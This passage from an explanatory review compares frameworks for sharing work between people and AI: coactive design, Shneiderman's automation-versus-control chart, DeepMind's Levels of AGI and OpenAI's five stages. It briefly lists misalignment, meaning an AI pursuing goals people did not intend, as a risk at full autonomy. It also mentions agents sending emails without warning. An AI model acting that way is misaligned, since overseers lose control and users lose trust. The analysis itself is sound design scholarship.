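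| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What must be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Person | Assistant, by suggesting angles the person missed | To the assistant: who will read the report, and why |
| Finding sources | Assistant, quickly but with gaps; person, slowly | Person, by naming important authors or journals | Where the assistant searched and what it couldn't open |
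| Writing the draft | Either, though the assistant may misread a source | Person, by correcting the outline first | Which sources each paragraph uses |
| Attaching a reference to each claim | Either, but neither is fully reliable | Each can check the other's choices | The supporting passage, next to the claim |
| Checking that each source exists | Either, with access to a catalogue | Person, for sources that aren't online | The catalogue entry |
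| Judging whether it supports the claim | Person, slowly; assistant, less reliably | Assistant, by listing the doubtful cases first | The passage in context, and the reason for the doubt |
| Approving the report | Person | Assistant, by listing what nobody has checked | Every unresolved problem |

The row on attaching references leads to three specific requirements. For observability, the assistant should show the passage it relied on beside each claim. For predictability, it should mark every claim for which it found no source, because if it marks only some, the person can't assume that an unmarked claim has one. For directability, the person should be able to reject a source and have the assistant revise only the sentences that depend on it. The assistant must then also keep track of which sentences depend on which source, so this requirement creates another, as in the guide dog example.

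Two assistants at the same level of automation can require very different amounts of checking. Suppose both write a complete draft for the person to accept or reject, but one puts the supporting passages beside the claims and the other lists only titles at the end. Checking 40 references with the first assistant takes 20 minutes, at 30 seconds each. With the second, it takes more than three hours if finding each passage takes five minutes.

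The table also suggests where the assistant should pause. An assistant that goes from request to finished report in one step has the same weakness as the recorded grasp. By the time the person notices an unreliable source, the whole argument may depend on it. If the assistant stops after finding the sources, the person can remove the unreliable one before the assistant writes the draft.

But the table records what people can do, and they may not do it. A person who can judge whether a source supports a claim may stop reading after 30 correct references in a row. Interdependence analysis doesn't predict when that will happen, so designers would still need to test how carefully people check.

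### What the robot competition shows

Johnson and colleagues' team won the Virtual Robotics Challenge in a field of 26 teams. It scored 52 of a possible 60 points, and the second-place team scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, and Johnson and colleagues attribute their score to the team's ability to recover.

Some details support that explanation. The operators used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands, but had kept an older method that moved each joint separately. They needed it for the remaining 1%, and would have failed three of the five hose runs without it. A team that had settled on a single best division of labour might have removed the older method.

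The result is still weak evidence for the method. The competition didn't assign teams to different methods, and the winners may have had better programmers or better walking software. The people who reported the result also invented the method. They admit that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it, but claim that coactive design makes the process repeatable. Testing that claim would mean giving similar teams the same task, having only some of them use interdependence analysis, and comparing how their users perform, including when something goes wrong.

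The language of teamwork also carries a risk. Kaliardos complains that people call automation a "team member" without defining its functions. Coactive design largely avoids this problem because it requires designers to write down who needs to see or change what. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome the idea of teamwork but warn against relying on it alone, since any single idea can keep designers from considering others.

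Kaber proposes that designers use levels early on, to sketch who might do what, and coactive design later, once they know the planned workflow and what each party can do. This is practical, but the early sketch could lock in a bad division of labour. The recorded grasp gives some reason for concern, because the team first automated the whole movement and learned what the operator had been contributing only through repeated failures.

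### The cost for open-ended work

Interdependence analysis takes much more effort than choosing a level of automation. Designers need a breakdown of the task before they start, and they must know what each party can do and under what conditions. They must also update the table as the design changes. For example, the operator of the simulated robot could see the hose only after the team built a video display, so a rating that assumed this view would have been wrong a few weeks earlier.

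The table also grows quickly. With two parties, each subtask needs four ratings, because either party can do the work while the other helps, so the seven subtasks in the report need 28. Adding a second agent raises this to nine ratings per subtask, or 63 in all. With *n* parties and *s* subtasks, the total is *sn*².

Working together also uses resources while the system is running. DARPA limited the teams' bandwidth to encourage robots that could work on their own, and Johnson and colleagues accepted a penalty for sending more data so that the operator could take part. In an office, the equivalent resource is people's time, which they spend reading what the assistant shows them and answering its questions. For a report that only one person will read, a full set of passages to check and pauses for questions may not be worth that time.

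The robot team had nine months to prepare for three tasks whose general form it knew in advance. The vendor of a general-purpose assistant can't prepare this way, because each kind of request would need its own table. Replacing the underlying model could also change many of the ratings at once. An assistant that becomes much better at matching references to claims needs less help with that subtask, and a design that still makes people check every match would waste their time.

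The vendor could analyse common or risky requests and reuse the results where tasks overlap. Showing the passage that supports a claim would help with a legal letter as well as a report.

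## Can automation and human control both be high?

Coactive design needs a new table for every task. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a chart that a designer can sketch in a minute. One axis shows how much the computer does, and the other shows how much control the person has.

Shneiderman objected in 2020 that the ten-level scale puts automation and human control on a single line, so more automation always means less human control. A phone camera is one of his counterexamples. The camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. The user still frames the picture, chooses the moment, and can tap the screen if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it.

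He therefore urges designers to aim for the top right of the chart, where automation and control are both high, especially when a task is complex and poorly understood. His 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, expands the argument with chapters on design and oversight. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) describes the goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control.

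### Four ways to relieve pain

Shneiderman illustrates the four quadrants with everyday objects and with designs for giving pain relief to hospital patients:

| Human control | Automation | Everyday examples | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip delivers a fixed dose at regular times |
| High | Low | Cycling, playing the piano, baking | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose |
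| Low | High | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers | A machine chooses the doses using the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | High | Cameras, lifts | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a machine works out a suitable dose |

To prevent overdoses, the simple trigger typically stops working for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and limits the total over one to four hours. The machine that chooses doses by itself has sensors, but they can't measure how much pain the patient feels. In the last design, the patient supplies that information by squeezing the trigger. The device also explains why it limits the medicine, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of such devices across the hospital.

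Shneiderman doesn't want every product to combine high automation with high human control. He accepts full computer control where a person has no time to act, as with an airbag, provided that the designers test the system extensively and keep monitoring it in use. He also accepts full human control where people want to master a skill or enjoy the activity, as when learning the piano.

He also warns against too much of either. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that its anti-stall software couldn't fail, so they left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes. To prevent them, some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test, and jet engines won't reverse their thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

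Shneiderman put the dangers at the outer edges of the chart, leaving room inside them for devices such as the pacemaker. Some later summaries extend his warnings to whole quadrants. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) labels high automation with low control "over-automation", and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also treats that combination as a fault. By that standard, a pacemaker would be badly designed.

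Each safeguard takes away some control by design, so the best position isn't the extreme top right corner. Shneiderman advises designers to consider how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it, but he gives no rule for turning the answers into a position on the chart.

### Previews, undo buttons and tools

Shneiderman proposes a set of design rules he calls the Prometheus Principles. The screen should show the things a person is working on and what the machine is doing to them. People should be able to say what they want and then revise it, and actions should be quick, small and reversible. The machine should acknowledge each request, show its progress and report when it has finished.

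A lift follows most of them with very little equipment. The button lights up when someone presses it, a display shows which floor the lift has reached, and a tone sounds when it arrives. Passengers don't need to know anything about the algorithm that coordinates several lifts, because they can see whether the lift is doing what they asked, and firefighters can override it.

The book also recommends previews of what a machine is about to do and audit trails that record what it did, according to The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022). Previews seem especially useful for agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes students who were surprised when OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, wrote files or sent emails without warning. The paper compares them to pilots confused by cockpit automation that did something correct but unexpected. A preview could have prevented the surprise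 without changing what the agent did.

But previews are harder to provide for generative AI than for a camera, because nobody can see a paragraph before the model has written it. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023) mentions a music tool with a slider for temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random. Novices dragged the slider to its extremes to find out what the AI could do. That is a sensible way to learn if they can discard the results, so an assistant may need a good undo button instead of a preview.

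Shneiderman also wants designers to think of computers as tools. According to HFES's review, he prefers "supertools" to intelligent agents, remotely operated machines to robot teammates, control centres to systems that work alone, and useful appliances to social robots.

Shneiderman was already debating this question publicly in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, as he recalls in *Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew their users' interests. *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction* (Sadeghian and Hassenzahl, 2023) quotes her as telling him that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would still want someone else to fix it.

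Maes is right that people often want to hand over a whole job, but they can do that and still keep some control over it. Somebody who leaves a car with a mechanic still describes the problem, approves the price and can ask for the car back.

The choice between "tool" and "teammate" may matter less than either side suggests. Shneiderman rejects describing computers as "co-active partners", a description he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, but he wants automation to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. Those qualities are very close to the observability, predictability and directability that coactive design requires.

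Designers who disagree about whether to call a machine a tool or a teammate could still build the same screen. In *Tools or Teammates?*, an online discussion started by McCarthy (2023), Nancy Cooke argued that calling a machine a teammate doesn't put it in control, and that designing it to work well with people can make it more human-centred. Michael Rayo warned that "tool" can mislead too, because it hides how a machine's output affects people's thinking.

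### What counts as control?

The chart puts a cyclist at the top left and a lift passenger at the top right. Both have high control, although the cyclist makes every move and the passenger only picks a floor. The axes can be independent only if control can also mean something like choosing the goal. If it meant only making each move, the person would lose control with every move the machine took over, so no system could be high on both axes.

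The meaning changes in the same way between two of the pain-relief designs. With the simple trigger, patients control the dose and how often they get it, within the safety limits. With the automated trigger, they decide when to ask for pain relief, and the machine sets the dose. The hospital's control centre adds some human control, but for staff rather than patients.

Letting a person choose the goal isn't always enough to put a system in the top right, where automation and human control are both high. Shneiderman (2021) places lifts there in a set of slides. But Shneiderman (2020) judges that self-driving cars have too little human control, even though a passenger in a driverless taxi picks a destination much as a lift passenger picks a floor.

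The main difference is that a lift runs in a standard shaft with triply redundant safety systems, while a car may meet snow or a police officer directing traffic by hand. That is a good reason to want more ways to intervene in a car. But then what counts as "high" control depends partly on how likely the machine is to get into trouble, which is separate from how much control the person has.

The question is clearer if human control is separated into four kinds: control over goals, steps, stopping and undoing. A dishwasher's owner controls the goal by choosing a programme, and can stop the machine by opening the door to add a plate. The owner has very little control over the steps and cannot undo damage such as a broken glass.

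Shneiderman later divided control up himself, in a different way. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, describes four types:

- **Degree of control** replaces levels of automation, since a device such as cruise control can help drivers manage their speed better.
- **Shared control** gives the person some features and the computer others, as in a camera.
- **Time frames of control** let a machine handle the immediate work while people decide what happens over longer periods.
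- **Evolution of control** recognises that people hand over more as a technology improves, as drivers did with automatic gearboxes.

The time frames are particularly useful for aircraft, because one point on a chart can't show control over different timescales. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane from minute to minute, ground staff change flight plans from hour to hour, and airline managers decide on maintenance from week to week.

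In the same article, Shneiderman gives each of five driving tasks its own mixture of human and computer control. Choosing the route is mostly up to people, while parking can be highly automated. Setting the mixture task by task is good advice, but a designer who follows it needs a list of tasks more than a chart with two axes.

### Did the stages already allow this?

The stages-and-levels model of 2000 already allowed for high automation at one stage and human choice at another. With the train ticket app, for example, the traveller chooses the ticket and the app buys it every weekday. A camera's level of automation would also vary by stage.

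Shneiderman accepts that the four stages refined the older scale, but says they still imply that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, whose design procedure can lead to less automation as well as more.

His framework does draw attention to what the person can do once the machine has started, which a profile leaves out. Two dishwashers that do the same work would have the same profile even if only one let its owner open the door halfway through. The classical scale records whether a person can veto an action before it begins, but has no level for stopping it midway or reversing it afterwards.

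### Where does a spell-checker go?

People who use the chart disagree about where familiar products belong. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places a word processor with a spell-checker at low automation and low control. Shneiderman mentions spell-checking as automation that designers have carefully built to preserve the user's control.

Surgical robots are also hard to place on the two axes. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a 2022 review of Shneiderman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Angelique Taylor treats surgery with the Da Vinci robot as suited to high control and low automation, whereas Shneiderman cites surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control. Nobody can settle these disagreements by measuring, because the axes have no units. Shneiderman acknowledged this in 2020, when he called for research on objective measures of both automation and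 control.

*Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 108 papers about educational technology whose designers had involved teachers, students or other interested people. It classified 47% of the systems as high on both human control and automation, 32% as high on control and low on automation, 12% as low on both, and 10% as low on control and high on automation.

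To do this, they had to define the axes themselves. They judged automation by how complex the algorithms were and how many of the four stages the system supported, and rated systems that strictly follow fixed rules as low. A lift that follows fixed rules might therefore score low, although Shneiderman uses lifts as an example of high automation.

Their idea of control included whether users could configure the system. One system that predicted students' engagement and sent teachers early warnings counted as low control because the teachers couldn't adjust the reports. But the teachers still interpreted each warning, so they had a good deal of control over what happened to the student, even though they had little over the analysis.

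The 47% is therefore hard to interpret. The selection of papers probably raised it too, since designers who consult teachers may be more likely to give them control. The review also didn't compare how well people taught or learned with systems in different quadrants, so it can't show that the top right quadrant is best.

Measuring each kind of control separately would be easier. A tester could time how long an agent takes to stop, or count how many of its actions the user can reverse. Suppose an agent makes 190 file edits and sends ten emails to customers. The user can reverse the edits, which are 95% of the actions, but not the emails, which may matter more than all the edits together. The count would therefore need to account for the consequences of each action.

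### Can people watch everything they control?

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl object that the framework relies heavily on supervisory control, even though people are bad at monitoring machines. Their example is a highly automated car that suddenly hands control to the driver.

The objection is strong for work that runs for a long time without incident. It is weaker for cameras and lifts, since a photographer looks at the picture anyway and a passenger soon notices if the lift stops at the wrong floor.

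Shneiderman had already conceded some of this. He wrote in 2020 that people struggle to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, and in 2022 he suggested using AI to alert operators and give them immediate feedback on their performance. The Next Web reports a related objection, that few users will learn or bother with the controls, and his reply that better interfaces can solve this. His reply may be too hopeful, since in the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could check and correct an agent's actions were no better at judging when to trust it.

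Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also argue that human-centred models keep people in control simply by limiting what the automation may do. A rule that an agent must ask before every action does limit it, but an undo button lets the automation do just as much work while allowing the person to reverse it.

### Tests with generative AI

Much of the writing that applies the two axes to generative AI recommends them without testing them. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) uses them in a framework for training teachers, arguing that teachers don't have to choose between banning generative AI and surrendering their judgment to it. *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (2026) applies them to dictionary-making, where a language model might draft a definition. It concludes that editors have to balance automation and human control separately for each subtask, which requires systematic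 research on how well the models do each one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that automation and human control don't always move in opposite directions. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) sorted systems for making art and other creative work by how much control users had over the AI. It found 28 papers with no control, 16 with limited control and 18 with full control. Systems in which the AI didn't take the initiative tended to give users little or no control over its contributions. In one drawing program, for example, neither the person nor the AI could erase a line.

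*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared three ways of replying to an email: writing without AI, prompting an AI, and answering questions generated by an AI. People felt significantly less in control when answering questions than when using either of the other methods. Both AI methods helped to produce the reply, so people's sense of control seems to have depended on how they instructed the AI as well as on whether they used one. However, this result reflects how people felt, and someone who feels in control can still miss a mistake.

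The closest experiment is in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025). Twenty people tried two assistants built into Google Sheets and Figma, an interface design program. One assistant attempted the whole task from a typed request. The other automated only trivial or repetitive steps, showed users where to find the controls for the rest, and let them correct its interpretation of the request before it acted.

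People felt more in control with the second assistant, and they completed more tasks with greater accuracy. The fully automatic one saved time on simpler visual tasks, but it sometimes misread a request. For example, it coloured the entire sheet when asked to colour the values above 40 in one column. It ran on GPT-4, so a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

This result seems to fit the old trade-off, since the assistant with less automation gave people more control. However, Khurana and colleagues weren't testing Shneiderman's axes, and they didn't include the design he would probably recommend, an assistant that does the whole task but shows its planned changes first and lets the user correct them or reverse the result. Without that version, we can't tell from the experiment whether the automatic assistant felt less controllable because it did more or because it gave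 people fewer ways to intervene.

### A rewritten document and a long coding job

The four kinds of control come apart in two familiar products, a chat assistant that rewrites a document and a coding agent that works for hours:

| Control over | Chat assistant rewriting a document | Coding agent working for hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | The user asks for a shorter, friendlier version, and the assistant decides what to cut | The user describes a feature, and the agent fills in whatever the description leaves out |
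| **Steps** | Little during the rewrite, but the user can review each change if the product marks them | The user can limit its tools and files in advance and require approval for some actions |
| **Stopping** | Rarely matters, because the job takes seconds | Possible, but may leave the work half finished |
| **Undoing** | Easy if the user still has the original | Easy for files with saved versions, and often impossible for anything sent outside |

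The chat assistant seems to belong in the top right, where automation and human control are both high, since the user sets the goal and can always go back to the original. The user's control over the steps is more doubtful. If the assistant makes 120 marked changes and the user spends five seconds on each, the review takes ten minutes. If it rewrites every sentence, the marks are almost useless, and the user has to compare two documents. A user who doesn't compare them may never learn that the friendlier version dropped a condition from an offer.

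Sadeghian and Hassenzahl would add that the user's role has changed even if the review goes well, because "editing is not writing". An author who revises a machine's text may feel less responsible for it, which is a loss for a novelist but probably not for someone shortening an office parking notice.

Human control also depends on what happens to the document next. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) contrasts a workflow that saves a generated email as a draft with one that sends it. A draft lets the user decide whether to use the text, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that this choice doesn't by itself give people control over the action the text carries out. In the offer example, the user chose to send the email but didn't choose to drop the condition.

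The user's control over the coding agent's goals weakens as the job goes on. A request for a booking page doesn't specify whether customers can cancel, how long the site keeps their details or which old phones it supports. The agent may decide all three, though the user might have considered any of them part of the goal.

In *Preserving Human Agency and Accountability in Human-AI Teaming*, Muller compares this kind of use to batch processing, in which people start a job and receive a summary of the outcome. He writes that they increasingly see the steps but see less of the intermediate states of the work. An audit trail would record more, but a complete log of six hours' work may be too long for anyone to read. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl warn that explaining everything as it happens can overload people and make them accountable in name only.

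Pressing a stop button is easy, but if the agent has moved half of a customer database to a new format, stopping at once could be worse than letting it finish. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its models centres human control on shutdown and obedience to rules. Those requirements cover stopping the agent and limit the steps it can take, but neither by itself lets a user revise the goal or undo the work.

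Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo an agent's edits more easily than most office workers could, but undoing the edits doesn't recover the time. Suppose the agent chooses an unsuitable database in its first hour and builds on it for five more. The user can restore every file and still lose six hours of work. Saving a copy every hour wouldn't help much, because all the later copies contain the same mistake. To avoid this, the user would have needed to see the choice of database before the agent built anything on it.

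## How does the Levels of AGI proposal grade autonomy?

Shneiderman's chart shows how much a machine does and how much control a person has, but not how good the machine is at its job. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) wanted to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They admired how the driving levels had helped people discuss policy and progress, and proposed separate sets of levels for skill and independence. The first rates what a system can do when tested, and the second describes how people work with it.

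### What the system can do

The capability levels compare a system with people:

| Level | Performance | Example with a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| **0:** No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software |
| **1:** Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| **2:** Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri and Alexa |
| **3:** Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker |
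| **4:** Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| **5:** Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The grid's second column covers general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" and left every higher general level empty. Chatbots could already write short essays at the Competent level, but a general rating requires that level on most tasks, and they fell short in mathematics and factual accuracy.

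Morris and colleagues didn't settle which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 170 of 200 tasks, or 85%, is Competent if the pass mark is 80% but only Emerging if it is 90%.

The Levels of AGI framework rates a system on the tasks it has shown it can do, whether or not anyone lets it do them unsupervised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, gives the framework a high mark for stating clearly that autonomy is not a condition of the rating. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A highly capable system that always waits for instructions could therefore be AGI under DeepMind's framework but arguably not under OpenAI's charter.

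### From tool to agent

The autonomy table has six levels, each with examples and risks. The capability column below lists the systems that Morris and colleagues thought would likely make each level workable.

| Autonomy level | The person's part | Example | Capability needed | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0:** No AI | Does everything | Sketching on paper | None | Those that exist already |
| **1:** Tool | Controls the task and hands over mundane parts | Revising text with a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skill, disrupted industries |
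| **2:** Consultant | Calls on the AI, which then takes a substantial role | Having a language model summarise documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| **3:** Collaborator | Coordinates goals and tasks with the AI as an equal | Training at chess with a chess-playing AI | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
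| **4:** Expert | Gives guidance and feedback, or does subtasks, while the AI drives the interaction | Using AI to advance science, as in protein folding | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in humans' sense of being exceptional |
| **5:** Agent | None, since the AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant, which did not yet exist | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | AI that pursues the wrong goals, concentration of power |

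The entries in the capability column are predictions not based on experiments. Morris and colleagues also listed weaker systems that might be good enough, such as an Emerging AGI for the collaborator level.

Narrow systems tend to need a higher rating than general ones for the same autonomy level, because a general system's abilities are uneven. A chatbot rated only Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at summarising, which is the ability that matters to someone who needs documents summarised. The top three autonomy levels may also require the AI to know when to ask for help and to understand what the person it works with is thinking.

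### Possible doesn't mean advisable

Morris and colleagues' central claim is that greater capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Designers and users still have to choose the level of autonomy that suits the task, which may be well below the maximum.

Sometimes the right level of autonomy is none at all. Even if cars that can drive themselves anywhere become common, learners will still need to practise driving without automation, and examiners will need to watch them do it. Some people will also keep driving because they enjoy it. Similarly, a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can write an essay needs the pupil to write one without an AI assistant, however good the assistant is.

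The word "unlock" is slightly misleading. A company can give full autonomy to a bad system, such as an agent that books flights without asking and gets the dates wrong. A system's capability limits only how much autonomy is likely to work well. The word also suggests a video game, where a player who unlocks the next level naturally goes on to play it, and Morris and colleagues were arguing against thinking of autonomy this way.

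Interaction design also affects how much of a system's capability people get. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produced better images than most people can draw. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users struggled to write prompts that produced its best images.

People were choosing how much autonomy to give machines before 2023, as NASA's close control of its early Mars rovers shows. The DeepMind proposal adds a separate rating for capability, which makes that choice harder to overlook. If a model handled refunds as well as the best employee at the complaints desk, managers might still use it as a consultant so that staff stay in practice for unusual cases.

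### A relationship instead of a function

Morris and colleagues contrast their table with Sheridan's scales, which they call computer-centric because the scales grade how much control the designer gives up to the machine. Their own levels describe a working relationship, and they consider this approach compatible with Shneiderman's view that automation and human control can both be high.

The change makes the letter to the landlord easier to grade. The letter could be at Level 3 or Level 7 on the classical scale, but on the DeepMind table the assistant is fairly clearly a consultant, because it did a substantial part of the work after the user called on it.

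Levels of AGI also loses some distinctions that the classical scale makes. The classical scale separates an assistant that waits for approval before sending a message, one that sends it unless the user objects within a set time, and one that sends it and reports afterwards. Levels of AGI could class all three as consultants if the user asked for the message. The classical scale would therefore be more useful to an office deciding what its assistants may send to customers.

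### Who starts, who leads and who is skilled

The DeepMind levels share a fault with the classical ones in that the steps don't all change the same thing. At Level 2, the AI is a consultant that acts "only when invoked", so the level depends partly on who starts the interaction. Levels 3 and 4 depend on who leads it, and their definitions don't mention who starts. A coding agent that waits until someone gives it a job, then works on it for six hours, meets the condition for Level 2 and also fits the description of Level 4.

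The name "Expert" also implies skill, and the paper uses the same name for a capability level, so it lists Grammarly as an Expert system even though people use it as a tool. The protein-folding example also seems to mix skill with autonomy. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape better than the world's top scientists, but it does so when a scientist supplies the amino acid sequence, which sounds like the role of an outstanding consultant. It is hard to see how AlphaFold drives the interaction, so the example seems to have been placed at Level 4 because the system is so good.

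The label "Agent" for Level 5 is also confusing, because the word now covers much more than full autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026) reprint the table in *Defining AI Agents* and warn that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. They quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program that asks before it deletes a file could meet either definition and still be well short of Level 5.

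Level 5 is puzzling for another reason. Morris and colleagues write that their definition implies an AI that acts in line with human intentions without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Yet the first risk they list at this level is misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals people didn't intend. If acting in line with human intentions is part of the definition, a misaligned system isn't at Level 5. They probably mean that the danger comes from treating a system as a Level 5 agent before it meets the definition, but then somebody has to check its behaviour before assigning the level.

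In general, the risks are only loosely tied to the levels. The proposal lists mass job losses at Level 4, for example, but a firm could lay off half its translators because consultant-level software lets the other half do all the work.

An assistant's autonomy level can also change from one request to the next. Someone writing a grant proposal might ask an assistant to fix the commas, then to summarise five papers, and then spend half an hour debating with it what the project should be. The assistant has served as a tool, a consultant and a collaborator, though its capability hasn't changed. This is a smaller problem for Morris and colleagues than it was for people who tried to give a whole aircraft one level, because Morris and colleagues expected the same system to have different autonomy levels in different circumstances. But it does mean that "a Level 3 assistant" isn't a useful product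 label.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 the press reported another set of levels, which OpenAI had shared with its staff. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the definitions:

1. **Chatbots:** AI with conversational language
2. **Reasoners:** human-level problem-solving
3. **Agents:** systems that can take actions
4. **Innovators:** AI that can aid in invention
5. **Organizations:** AI that can do the work of an organization

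OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at the first stage and close to the second. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* describes the stages as a way to track progress towards software that can outperform humans. The stages rank capability, but the list does not specify which one counts as AGI. Goldman (2024) pointed out this omission in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*.

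A later stage on the list doesn't always mean more autonomy. The list can look like a scale of autonomy because it begins with a program that talks and ends with one that could replace a company, and Axios compared it to the schemes for fully autonomous vehicles. But a chemist could ask a fourth-stage innovator for promising molecules, discard most of them and test the rest by hand. That innovator would have less independence than a third-stage agent that spends an afternoon rearranging someone's calendar.

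Even the last stage doesn't settle how autonomous an AI is. Presgraves (2026) points out in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* that an AI able to do an organisation's work could still be a tool that does nothing until a board of directors approves each decision. TechRadar's *‘Entirely automating everything is not the future we want’* takes its title from a 2026 statement by the leaders of OpenAI, which drew up these stages, so the company doesn't present full automation as the goal.

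Axios also wrote that neither OpenAI's five levels nor Google's refer to AI acting on its own initiative. That is true of DeepMind's capability grid, but Axios overlooked the autonomy table in the same paper. The mistake is perhaps understandable, since people usually mean the grid when they refer to "the Levels of AGI".

Academic writers sometimes merge the two ideas too. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) define levels of human-AI collaboration by the machine's technology. An L3 system has a language model with memory and reflection, and an L5 system also has a personality and can work with other agents. They acknowledge that this view is technology-centred, and they want people to keep the final decision even at L5. The levels are meant to describe collaboration, but they don't show what the person does, and even an L5 system may need permission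 for everything.

If a company lets a new model send emails unsupervised only because the model did much better in tests, it has treated a test of capability as a decision about autonomy. The tests don't show whether the company could recall a bad email or whether customers would mind. Feng and colleagues, who use some of the same role names for the user, also argue that designers can set autonomy independently of capability.

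### What has changed since 2023

The latest version of the DeepMind paper keeps the same structure. Level 4 of the capability grid, originally "Virtuoso", is now "Exceptional", so older summaries use the earlier name. The examples and the entries marked "not yet achieved" still date from 2023.

Several of the same researchers have since worked on the missing test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing systems on private tasks that independent experts have checked, giving people the same tasks, and reporting the percentage of people that a system beats for each faculty. The ten scores would show the unevenness that a single level conceals. The paper illustrates the method with three imaginary systems and does not score a real one.

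The comparison group has also changed. The 2023 grid compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the new method uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so a "50th percentile" in one scheme is not the same as in the other. The difference could be large for specialised skills. A system that writes mediocre Latin would beat nearly everyone in a representative sample but might fall below the median among people who know Latin. The effect may be smaller in the new tests, which cover broad faculties rather than trades or school subjects.

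The 2026 framework has no autonomy levels, but it recommends separate tests of a system's propensities, such as its tendency to take risks, and of its performance in the actual job. Both would help someone decide how much independence to allow. Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, which makes capability and autonomy a little harder to separate. For example, adding a web browser can raise a model's score and also widens what it can do without anyone watching.

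### Placing the systems of 2026

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, noted that the systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging AGI on the DeepMind grid. That rating now looks too low for the best models, which do professional work far beyond what an unskilled person can do, but it is harder to say how much too low. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks inadequate for a reliable assessment, with large gaps in areas such as learning and attention.

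When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether this model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On the DeepMind grid, that belief could refer to very different levels. Morris and colleagues thought many common definitions best matched Competent AGI, which performs most tasks as well as the median skilled adult, but they placed the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional, which requires matching the top 1%. They predicted that a Competent AGI would probably make a good collaborator, while an Exceptional one might be fit to work as a fully autonomous agent.

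Presgraves considers DeepMind's autonomy levels a description of how people choose to deploy a system, and wanted to measure how far a system directs itself. Presgraves rated systems from 0 to 5 in seven areas, including memory and goal formation, and averaged each system's ratings separately for its behaviour during a user's task and while idle. During tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 2.29 and ChatGPT scored 1.57. While idle, they scored 0.57 and 0.86 respectively.

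These numbers warrant caution because Presgraves was the only rater, worked mostly from documentation available in May 2026, and had built the companion program that ranked highest. The finding about Claude Code's idle time is more reliable because other people can check it. Between tasks, the agent acted only on schedules that users had set, so without those schedules it should do nothing.

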